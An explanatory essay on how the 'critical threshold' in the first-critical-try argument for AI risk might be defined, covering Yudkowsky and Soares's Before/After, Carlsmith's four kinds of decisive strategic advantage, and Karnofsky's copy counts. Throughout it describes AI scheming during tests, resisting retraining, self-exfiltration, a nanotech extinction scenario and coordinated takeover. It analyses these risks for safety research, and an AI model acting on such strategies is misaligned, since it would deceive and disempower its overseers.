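# What makes an AI capability level "critical" in the first-critical-try argument

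## The argument and what its threshold has to do

The first-critical-try argument is one of the main arguments for expecting advanced artificial intelligence to be hard to make safe. It concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and choices acceptable to the people it affects. Engineers usually make a machine reliable by building one, watching how it fails and building a better one. According to the argument, this method stops working for AI at some point, because a capable enough system with bad aims could kill everyone or permanently take power away from humanity, and nobody could then build a better one. Alignment therefore has to work on the first critical try, which is the first time people rely on it in a situation where failure would be irrecoverable.

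Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism on MIRI's site. There he writes of a "dangerous" level of intelligence. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a divide between Before, when AI could not kill everyone if it chose to, and After, when it could. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analyzed the argument in detail in several essays.

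The critical threshold is the capability level, or the combination of abilities and circumstances, at which a first critical try begins. Writers disagree widely about where it lies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" over AI. Some authors required a system more intelligent than humans and others a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell required only a "sufficiently capable machine". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risk, likewise found no agreement among experts on what level or mix of abilities loss of control would require.

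### The premises

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. At some level of capability, a misaligned AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity.
2. People can safely test alignment methods only below that level, because above it a failed test would itself be the catastrophe.
3. Conditions above the level differ from conditions below it, in ways that could make a method that worked below fail above.
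4. So the methods must carry over from conditions in which people have tested them to conditions in which nobody has, without a fatal trial on the way.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that somebody will build a system above the critical level. Yudkowsky defends this by pointing to competition, since he expects five more actors to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Carlsmith leaves the question more open, and thinks people should try to keep any single AI from ever gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a position from which it would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried.

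The claim that a fatal level exists does not depend much on where that level is, but the rest of the argument does. One possible threshold is self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers outside its developer's control. An AI might reach that point fairly early, leaving little time for tests, but people might also find and delete the copies, so it is doubtful that misalignment at this level would be fatal. Another possible threshold is the ability to defeat every government and army on Earth at once. Misalignment at that level would surely be fatal, but developers would probably build many generations of weaker systems first, and the argument would have to show that experience with those systems is a poor guide. The argument must use the same threshold to show that the danger is near and that it is fatal.

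The premise about testing also depends on whether the threshold is a property of the AI alone. If it is, every test of a system above it is dangerous. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), instead distinguishes dangerous inputs, which are situations that give the AI a real option of going rogue successfully, from safe inputs, which don't. Under this distinction, developers can learn a good deal about a very capable system as long as they keep it confined. But he points out that safe inputs become scarcer as capability grows. An AI that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to hold a long conversation with, and one that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind ordinary computer security. Yudkowsky goes further and thinks that for an AI much smarter than its makers, producing outputs that people look at is probably dangerous enough.

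Existing research gives the testing premise some support. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three raters judged whether each study measured its intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold in real deployment. No study did well on the last criterion. The review suggests that responsible researchers may never be able to do well on it for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI would escape has to give it a real opportunity to escape.

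The remaining premise is that conditions change. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show how a change could matter. In the puzzle, "saferous" means "safe while E holds, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment. Every example of safe behaviour in training is also an example of saferous behaviour, so the training data cannot show which of the two the AI has learned. For the first-critical-try argument, the relevant E is that the AI has no real chance of taking over.

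On its own, the puzzle would count against all learning from experience. In Goodman's version, every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "green until next year, then blue", yet people still learn about emeralds. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that this particular E makes a difference. That reason is scheming, which means hiding misaligned aims in order to act on them later. A schemer that understood its position would have a motive to behave well for exactly as long as E held.

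How much else changes at the threshold depends on the gap in capability between the strongest system people have tested and the first one to cross. In the discussion under the computer scientist Boaz Barak's 2025 post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one commenter agreed that conditions differ once mistakes are fatal, but thought they might be similar in the ways that matter, much as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another replied that an agent able to take over has an incentive to defect that a weaker one mostly lacks. They can both be right, because a small step in capability keeps most things the same but may still make takeover possible, which is the one option that tests could not include.

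### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A catastrophe has three ingredients that are easy to confuse: capability is what a system could do if it tried, propensity is what it tends to try, and opportunity is what its access and surroundings let it do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as requiring all three, and compares an AI that has access to cloud computing with a customer service chatbot. If the same model did both jobs, its weights and underlying abilities would be identical, but only the cloud agent could start up new machines or send its weights elsewhere, so the two would differ in opportunity. Two cloud agents with the same skills and access differ in propensity if one tries to copy itself while the other gets on with its work. A third agent that has the access and makes the attempt, but fails the identity check that a cloud provider requires of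 new customers, lacks the capability.

Alignment works on propensity. Whether a given moment is a critical try depends on the AI's ability and circumstances, because alignment is needed to prevent the damage only when the AI could do it and is in a position to do it. The definition of the threshold therefore mentions both. Stix and colleagues similarly describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause loss of control once something such as misalignment sets it off. The dependence on circumstances also gives a reason for hope. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that an AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not at every capability level and on every conceivable input.

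In the first-critical-try argument, "irrecoverable" harm is damage from which humanity could not recover, including permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Stix and colleagues classify imagined incidents by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Their "strict" class contains only permanent and maximally severe outcomes, such as human extinction. An incident in their "bounded" class may do enormous damage and still be containable, though with great difficulty. A bounded disaster, however terrible, does not count as irrecoverable because the survivors could learn from it through oversight, meaning the testing, monitoring and correction by which people notice and stop unwanted AI behaviour.

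### Critical tries outside AI

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that critical tries are common. An act is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it relies on that assumption and would be disastrous if the assumption were false. Someone who sips from a newly bought bottle of water is betting their life that nobody has poisoned it. They couldn't learn from being wrong, but the bet is a good one because poisoning is so unlikely. His larger example is a small experiment near a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that ended humanity, nobody could revise the safety protocol afterwards. Every existential risk rules out learning from failure in this way, but that is no great reason to worry if the evidence shows that the experiment is extremely unlikely to cause such an eruption.

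The word "first" also matters less than it seems to, because anyone who wants a failure never to happen has to avoid it on every try. In AI, a safe system above the threshold would probably have more powerful successors, and each would be a new try. Carlsmith adds that later tries need not be as hard, because a first success would be meaningful evidence that the method works, and the resulting AI could help with the next try.

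If the evidence about the volcano were less clear and left a 10% chance of disaster, running the experiment would be reckless. But Carlsmith notes that the scientists would not necessarily have to do anything difficult to survive. The rock might make every way of running the experiment safe without the scientists knowing it. A developer unsure whether a model is scheming could be in the same position if ordinary training turns out not to produce schemers. The gamble would still be unacceptable, but "we must get this right" can mean either that the task takes great skill or only that the facts need to be favourable.

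People do sometimes succeed at hard technical feats on the first try. His example is the moon landing, which he says worked because engineers had practised in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough to justify confidence. AI developers can also learn from lower-stakes failures. They might catch a model in a failed takeover attempt, which writers on AI risk call a warning shot. Yudkowsky himself accepts that weaker systems yield many kinds of information. The dispute is over whether that information is enough, and the fact that failure is final does not settle that question.

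"Failure would be fatal" does not by itself show that failure is likely. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith says he is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He lists five further difficulties as the case for thinking AI is unlike Bob. Developers may be unable to judge whether an AI's behaviour is good, or to produce good behaviour even when they can recognise it. They cannot yet test some situations they would like to, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer. The AI may be working against their efforts, and they understand little of what goes on inside it. People can accept all the premises and still disagree widely about the odds because they weigh these difficulties differently. One person's estimate can also change a lot while the stakes stay the same. The AI news outlet Transformer, in *No, alignment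 isn't solved* (2026), reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

### Three tests for a definition

The argument relies on its threshold in several places, so the definition should pick out a point at which misalignment would be irrecoverable and safe testing is no longer possible. A threshold set at self-exfiltration may not meet the first condition. An absurdly high threshold would meet both, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether the next systems developers build are dangerous.

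A definition should also not make the argument true by wording alone. If "critical" just means "such that failure is fatal", then failure at the critical level is fatal by definition, whatever actual machines are like. A commenter under Carlsmith's 2024 essay complained that if AI does kill everyone, there will of course have been some moment when this became inevitable, and that saying so adds no information. Even a defender of Yudkowsky and Soares, writing under Barak's post, allowed that, given how the book defines Before and After, takeover is "somewhat tautologically" a more serious strategy After. A stipulated meaning can still help state the problem clearly, but to support a prediction, the definition has to name a feature of the AI or its surroundings that could turn out not to make misalignment fatal.

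Finally, it should be possible to tell whether a system meets the definition, preferably before anyone relies on it. Carlsmith warns that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. He also expects many near-term safety cases to be inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it could not do the harm even if it tried. Anyone who relies on such an argument is making a critical try that depends on a claim about capability, so a mistake about where the threshold lies can be as deadly as a mistake about alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even if experts agreed on thresholds, capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which would make a crossing hard to recognise. Published assessments can also lag behind new models. The review by Uuk and colleagues appeared in October 2026 and covers models released up to mid-2025.

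Passing all three tests at once is hard. The threshold "would succeed in taking over if it tried" is very close to what the argument needs, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would confirm it. Whether a model can copy files to a rented server is easy to check in a laboratory, but connecting that ability to the end of human control takes a good deal more argument.

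## Critical as the point where failure cannot be survived

Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI has crossed the critical threshold once nobody would get a second attempt if it turned on humanity. A perfectly aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would also be above the threshold, so crossing it is not itself a disaster. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that the builders of a safe system would have to run it in conditions where it could kill everybody. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

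### Five examples of a dangerous system

Yudkowsky's phrase about a "dangerous" level of intelligence suggests a single scale with a mark on it, but the five examples he gives in item 3 of the list, which he published in 2022, don't fit on one. Each of them joins an ability to a channel, meaning some way for the ability to affect the outside world. (A "nanosystem" is machinery built at the scale of molecules.)

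| Example | What the system is able to do | The channel it acts through |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Build a nanosystem | Its operators have explicitly authorized it to build one |
| (b) | Build a nanosystem, and get onto the internet without permission | A person it pays to put the ingredients together |
| (c) | Get onto the internet without permission, and build an AI smarter than itself | The computers it manages to hack |
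| (d) | Treat people as machinery to be manipulated | Any two-way contact with people, authorized or not |
| (e) | Improve itself until it can do (b) or (d) | Whatever (b) or (d) would then use |

Examples (a) and (b) require the same engineering skill. The system in (a) needs no other skill because somebody has told it to go ahead, while the one in (b) must also break out and hire help. A developer could therefore push a system over the threshold by giving it a permission, without changing its weights. The system in (d) might know no chemistry and still be deadly because it is so good at manipulating people. No single test score would sensibly rank the molecular engineer and the manipulator by danger, and a low score on either skill wouldn't show that a system is safe. Example (e) fits the pattern less well because it concerns what a system could turn itself into, so testers would have to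 consider abilities that the system doesn't have yet.

Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky writes the danger as "intelligence*capability". By "capability" he seems to mean something close to opportunity, since his example is being able to produce outputs that people look at. Read as a product, the formula implies that great intelligence makes up for very little opportunity, and that a system with no opportunity is harmless however intelligent it is.

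He also gives an example of what an AI might do through such a channel. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. The AI is left with machinery that does not depend on human infrastructure. Without it, an AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon stop working.

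Nobody has built such a factory, and Yudkowsky offers the story only as a lower bound on what a powerful enough mind could do. Examples (c) and (d) don't mention nanosystems, so a reader who thinks nanosystems are impossible must still answer those two. But (c) ends with a smarter AI and (d) with a manipulated human. To get from there to everyone's death, Yudkowsky relies on a general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with a moderately good channel to the world would easily acquire the rest of what it needs. Someone who doubts that claim can agree that the threshold combines ability and access but put it much higher than he does.

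### Before and After

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines the critical point, whereas the 2022 list gave examples. The definition, as quoted in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides AI development into Before and After. Before, an AI is neither powerful enough to kill everyone nor capable enough to resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish the two abilities in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, where they write that developers must align an AI before it is able to kill them "or, separately, to resist being aligned".

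The two powers could arrive at different times. Suppose the power to resist comes first. An AI that understood how its training works might give the answers its trainers want and keep its own aims, long before it could defeat an army. Before would then be over, although After had not begun. People could survive a failure in this interval, since they could still notice that something was wrong, switch the system off and train another. But they could no longer repair that particular system by further training, and perhaps could not tell that it needed repair. If they trusted its good behaviour and kept making it stronger, or let it help train its successors, a mistake from the interval would become fatal later, and their last good chance to fix it would have passed while the system was still too weak to kill them.

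A system might also gain the power to kill before it gains any skill in protecting its goals. A system like the one in example (a), which builds molecular machinery on request, could be deadly in this way. Its developers could retrain it whenever they liked, which would be better than facing a system that resists, but they would have to find the fault without watching the system act on it.

Alignment therefore has to be in place before the first of the two powers arrives, and it still has to hold after the second. The longer the gap between them, the longer a method has to keep working while people can neither correct nor fully test it. Only the power to kill makes failure irrecoverable, so it marks the first critical try in the strict sense, though the power to resist may set an earlier deadline for getting ready.

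According to the supplement, an AI After differs from an AI Before in that it correctly sees itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to trying out a co-worker as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. The townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

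Developers could try to fake the missing option by convincing a weaker AI that it could take over and training it to decline. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI which falls for this is less capable than the one that matters, and that hearing about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. Another proposal is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it can never be sure that it has reached the real world. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* they answer that today's AIs can already recognise many tests. They also argue that reading an AI's internal states would not be enough without a theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent, and that nobody could have tested that theory in the conditions that matter.

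These replies defeat any claim that a faked opportunity proves a system safe, but they are weaker against the claim that it provides evidence. If a model declines an opportunity it believes is real, that is some evidence of how it treats such opportunities. How much this evidence applies to a smarter successor depends on how similar the two models are.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a story from physics to argue that a large amount of evidence may still be the wrong evidence. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, and will destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newtonian mechanics want to accept. Their theory has succeeded in a thousand domains, with only small anomalies such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. But the delivery requires speeds near that of light, where the theory fails, and Earth is destroyed. The story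 works because physicists now know that Newton's laws break down at those speeds. Nobody knows whether a comparable break lies between Before and After, so the story supports caution without estimating the odds.

### One machine or many

In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He complains there that people keep taking "one try" to mean that a machine wins instantly. In this version, the danger begins once the world's combined machine capability would be enough to kill everyone if it were turned on them. The supplement had already covered this case with the phrase "AI ecosystem", which it used alongside a single AI.

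On this account, no single model has to be critical. A million copies of a model, each harmless alone, might together be critical. Humanity could cross the threshold without anyone training a new model, by running more copies or connecting them to more factories, banks and armies. Testers who examined one copy at a time would miss the change.

The total is only dangerous if enough of the AIs act together, or at least fail to stop one another. Some people therefore hope that several superintelligences would police each other, because each would want to preserve an orderly balance. Yudkowsky's main reply is that this is one more plan nobody can test at full scale. If it fails, everyone dies, so having several AIs doesn't give humanity a second try.

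He also expects it to fail. Superintelligences could negotiate until they reached a bargain close to Pareto-optimal, where none of them could do better without another doing worse. If none of them cared about people, leaving the Earth and its sunlight to humanity would waste resources that they could divide among themselves. This prediction needs stronger assumptions than his point about testing. It assumes that the AIs can make bargains that hold and, as he specifies, that nobody has learned to align any of them. If even one powerful AI cared about people, a bargain that satisfied it would probably have to leave humanity alive.

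Gradual progress doesn't remove the threshold either, although critics such as Barak think it would give people many chances to learn. In a comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky says the gap is between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if the transition is smooth, lessons from the first kind must still generalise to the second. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, gives an example in his response to the philosopher William MacAskill, *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. A ruler feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. There will still be a first day on which a coup would succeed, and until then the ruler has only seen how the general behaves when a coup would fail. The slow growth does give the ruler time, which helps if he can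 use it to learn more about the general or to raise other troops.

### Space probes, forts and a trustee

One of the analogies in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, the Viking 1 lander, illustrates the loss of the ability to correct mistakes. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it a software update to manage its ageing battery. The update mistakenly overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update that could have fixed the error. Similarly, a plan to retrain a faulty AI fails if the fault blocks retraining.

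The Mars Observer illustrates the difference between testing and use. NASA launched the probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours, which built up in the feed lines during the weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes. Engineers could spin a probe in a centrifuge or put it in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth would have faithfully reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

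Yudkowsky concludes that untested conditions can defeat careful people who understand their machine far better than anyone understands an AI. The example supports that, but one lost probe cannot show how often first attempts fail. He chose a mission that failed, and he allows that most space probes succeed. Barak complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that the book likewise dwells on reactors and spacecraft that had accidents and never mentions all the ones that worked. The case also has no bearing on scheming, because the valve had no aims.

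The Maginot Line is an example that involves an opponent. France began building this chain of forts in 1929, drawing on the lessons of the First World War. Its planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they expected to delay a German army for at least three days and probably a week, long enough for French troops to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans came through the forest quickly, under air cover, and France fell.

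Yudkowsky uses the story against the claim that many small AI failures give us many tries. French soldiers had many tries at winning a skirmish, but France had only one at the war. A new shoe company can likewise redesign its shoe many times but usually gets one chance as a business. The invasion was also gradual, with one battalion following another, but France had no time to rebuild the line before the next battalion arrived.

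The value of gradual progress therefore depends on whether people can learn and rebuild faster than the danger grows, and an analogy can't settle that for AI. Having only one try also doesn't mean the odds are bad. Germany had only one try at the invasion too, and it succeeded. France's allies freed it four years later, so its defeat was recoverable in a way that a successful AI takeover would not be.

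The trustee is the closest of these analogies to the AI case. Suppose a family wants to know whether it can trust a man with a billion dollars, so it lends him ten dollars, and he pays it back. An honest man would repay the loan, but so would a sensible thief, because ten dollars is not worth losing the chance at a billion. The man is no smarter when he receives the billion, but the change in his opportunity is enough to make the test uninformative. In a companion example, the philosophers of a Greek city watch a boy to find out whether he would make a trustworthy dictator. The boy's mind changes along with his opportunity, as an AI's would if it kept growing in capability.

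The ten-dollar trial doesn't show how many trustees are dishonest, though, and people do hand fortunes to trustees. They look at how a trustee has handled larger and larger sums, and they can rely on auditors and courts if something goes wrong. Developers can imitate some of this by giving an AI more responsibility in steps and monitoring what it does. They can't imitate the courts, which act after a theft, because nobody would be able to run a court after a successful AI takeover.

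### A threshold that nobody can locate

Yudkowsky and Soares define this threshold as the point where failure is irrecoverable. Because this defines the threshold by the result of failure, it gives a developer nothing to measure. Two people could accept the definition and still disagree by a decade about when humanity will reach the threshold. Counting all the machine capability in the world makes the problem worse, because nobody has a unit for adding it up.

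Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where this point lies. Barak describes their book's image of a ladder in the dark, on which each rung brings a larger reward and the top one explodes and kills everyone. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another page of the supplement, compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in fog. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* says that the next great jump might take only a model three or four times larger, or might take a new architecture and a decade of science. Those two pages are mainly about points at which AI would begin to improve very fast, which may differ from the point at which it could kill everyone. But developers who can't predict what their next system will be able to do also can't say in advance whether it will be deadly.

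Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the argument works without specifying where the critical level is. Suppose capability rises through numbered levels and failure becomes fatal at level N. Whatever N is, people can survive failed experiments only below it, and their methods then have to work at N and above. Yudkowsky and Soares say the conclusion doesn't depend on the speed of progress either. It only requires that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

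The answer establishes that there is a gap to cross, wherever it lies, but not that current methods will fail on the other side. Bensinger describes the book's view of work on existing AIs as "insufficient, not irrelevant". MacAskill replied that he doesn't see how anyone can be so confident that the work won't be sufficient. The location of N matters here because if N is close, developers will reach it with roughly the methods they have now, and if it is far away, they may have years of survivable failures to learn from first.

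In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky separately argues that many alignment problems of superintelligence will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. One such problem is an AI that deliberately deceives its programmers. If, knowing nothing else, we guess that this problem is about the median in order of appearance, then around half of the problems will first appear after it does. Researchers could try to produce the later ones early, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in a laboratory, and find solutions there that still worked when the real problems appeared.

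The weak point is the step from "after deception" to "too late", because a problem may appear after deception but still well before an AI could kill everyone. Researchers are already studying strategic deception in existing models, as the review by Uuk and colleagues shows, so many of the later problems may show up while people can still learn from them. We therefore can't infer from the halfway guess how many problems will first appear above the threshold.

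Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people have to act before they are certain where the threshold is, because nobody will be certain until it is too late. Taken alone, this would have been a reason to stop at chess programs. In practice, they and their colleagues treat some systems as safely below the threshold. Bensinger, for instance, says that self-driving cars and narrow AI for medical research are separate issues from the race to superintelligence. To make that judgement, he needs at least a rough idea of which features bring a system close to the threshold. The five examples from 2022 provide one, though the definition of Before and After doesn't. A self-driving car cannot design molecular machinery, break into other computers or talk a stranger into helping it. It would take much more work to show that an agent that writes software, hires contractors and talks to thousands of people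 a day is safely below the threshold.

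## Critical as the ability to take over

A developer could defend such an agent by arguing that any takeover attempt would fail. That defence points to another definition of the critical threshold, which Carlsmith develops in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He places the first critical try at the first point, if there is one, where AIs hold a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe because AIs are unable to disempower them, and afterwards only as long as the AIs choose not to. Yudkowsky and Soares draw their line between Before and After at much the same point, but Carlsmith breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how many AIs would have to act and whether they would have to work together.

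### The lead of a single project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, his answer depended on the gap between the leading project and its rivals. In the historical races he considered, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A lead that short could still be enough if AI progress accelerates, because a project that begins its final period of rapid progress shortly after the leader may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

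Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the opposing view in the same post. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that the team might not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the main armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the reverse. He made an exception for abrupt changes in the value of different resources, which might suddenly take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%.

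Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), describes a similar objection he had often heard, that AI will grow continuously across many projects and coalitions will form against whichever one is in front. Kokotajlo disagrees, but both sides are asking about one project or one AI. Grace notes that the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without having a DSA, because they might work for different owners and not act as a unit. Carlsmith's definitions cover cases where the copies do act together, or where they all misbehave separately.

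### Four kinds of advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of DSA.

| Kind of DSA | The situation | What has to happen for disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI would take over if it tried, without help from other AIs | That AI tries |
| Coordination | A set of AIs would take over if they worked together, and they are able to work together | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose power if a set of AIs all sought power in harmful ways within a short period, even separately | All of them do so within that period |
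| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | All of them do so at some time in that longer period |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid unilateral DSAs by spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology, so that the rest of the world stays strong compared with any one AI. This would be hard if one AI started far ahead or could quickly copy and improve itself. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) he calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a unilateral DSA if capabilities escalated extremely fast, though he doesn't think this is obvious.

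He expects coordination DSAs to be harder to avoid, largely because of the methods people would use to avoid unilateral ones. People might need a superintelligent AI to keep out a superintelligent hacker, or to supervise an assistant whose work no human can follow. A country facing an army run by AI might want one of its own. Each of these defences gives AIs more of the world's power, and the defending AIs and the AIs they guard against might together be able to defeat everyone else.

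That result is not inevitable. Carlsmith lists defences that don't rely on AI agents, including AI systems that don't pursue goals, ordinary tools that people can verify, and human effort. Some kinds of defence may also be easier than attack. Even if the guards are powerful AIs, they may have no private channel for planning a revolt. He thinks research on preventing AIs from coordinating is neglected and could help with systems somewhat more capable than humans, but preventing coordination among highly superintelligent ones looks difficult to him. He concludes that some set of AIs will probably gain a coordination DSA if development continues unabated.

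Carlsmith considers a short-term correlation DSA even harder to avoid, because blocking communication would not prevent it. One AI might escape from its developer and spread across server farms in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere a few days later without knowing about the first. Disaster would be very unlikely if every AI had to move at exactly the same moment. But a war or natural disaster could make a power grab more promising for many AIs at once. One AI's revolt could also prompt others to join, either because they want a share of the winnings or because their own position will worsen if the revolt fails. A commenter on the essay adds that almost any outside event could serve as the signal.

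Long-term correlation DSAs are easier to avoid than short-term ones because people have more time to deal with each AI before the next one acts. But if one did arise, it would be more worrying, since the AIs would not need to misbehave so close together in time.

Which of the four counts as "critical" affects both when AIs reach the threshold and how much has to go wrong at that point for disaster to follow. As AIs gain power, the world will probably become vulnerable to many of them misbehaving at once before it becomes vulnerable to any single one. A threshold based on short-term correlation is therefore likely to come early, but disaster at that point might require several separately trained AIs to turn on people in the same week.

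How reassuring this is depends on how correlated misalignment is across the AIs. Suppose three AIs each have a 10% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 0.1%, but if the AIs share a flaw from a common training method, it could be as high as 10%. Carlsmith expects misalignment to be highly correlated among copies of one model, and thinks some correlation would persist between AIs from different companies that use similar techniques.

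Groups of people already have something like a coordination DSA. Carlsmith observes that nobody today could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but that some groups perhaps could take over together, at least within a single country. A country's soldiers, for example, could usually overthrow its government if they all agreed to. People are fairly comfortable with this, partly because most soldiers don't want a coup and partly because a coup is hard to organise. Carlsmith asks how much each reason contributes to that comfort, and whether AIs would face the same obstacles to organising.

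### One set of models, four answers

A capability level can be critical under one definition but not under another. In a hypothetical case, three companies each run a single copy of a powerful model. Governments can put down a revolt by any one or two of the models, but not by all three at once, and they need a month to recover from each revolt. The companies have closed every channel the models could use to plan together.

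None of the three models has a unilateral DSA, and together they have no coordination DSA because they can't coordinate. But if all three happened to revolt in the same week, humanity would lose, so there is a short-term correlation DSA. If they revolted four months apart, governments would defeat them one at a time, so there is no long-term correlation DSA.

Suppose an engineer connects the three models to a shared message service that nobody monitors. Their weights haven't changed, but they now have a coordination DSA. Or suppose the channels stay closed but governments need a year to recover from a revolt instead of a month. The damage from revolts four months apart would then accumulate, and the models would have a long-term correlation DSA. If governments let their defences decay until they couldn't stop even one model, each model would have a unilateral DSA. A test of the models' skills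 would give the same result in all these cases.

### The world's defences

Whether an AI has a DSA depends on what the other side has. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be quite insufficient today. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, where the skill needed to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Better vaccines and disease surveillance could therefore raise the threshold without any change to AI.

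Carlsmith points out that the defences will also change before the first superintelligence arrives. Somewhat weaker AIs will already exist, and developers will probably have used them to improve computer security and look for weaknesses in the monitoring of their successor. Rival projects will have strong AIs too. He says it is unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat better than humans. But this argument for a higher unilateral threshold depends on the weaker AIs staying loyal, which raises the coordination problem again.

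Historical cases show how hard it is to judge whether someone has a DSA. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local rebels accounted for much of the Spaniards' success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too, and might take over by advising one side in a human war.

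The same readers disagreed about the United States just after the Second World War, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it. If people can't settle such a question even with historians' knowledge of both sides, a developer would struggle to settle it in advance for a new kind of system facing the whole world.

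### The number of copies

The balance also depends on how many AIs are running. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He assumes an AI that can do anything a human can do while working remotely from a computer. Purely to examine whether such AIs would win, he also assumes that they all want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it.

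Karnofsky's numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on each computer.

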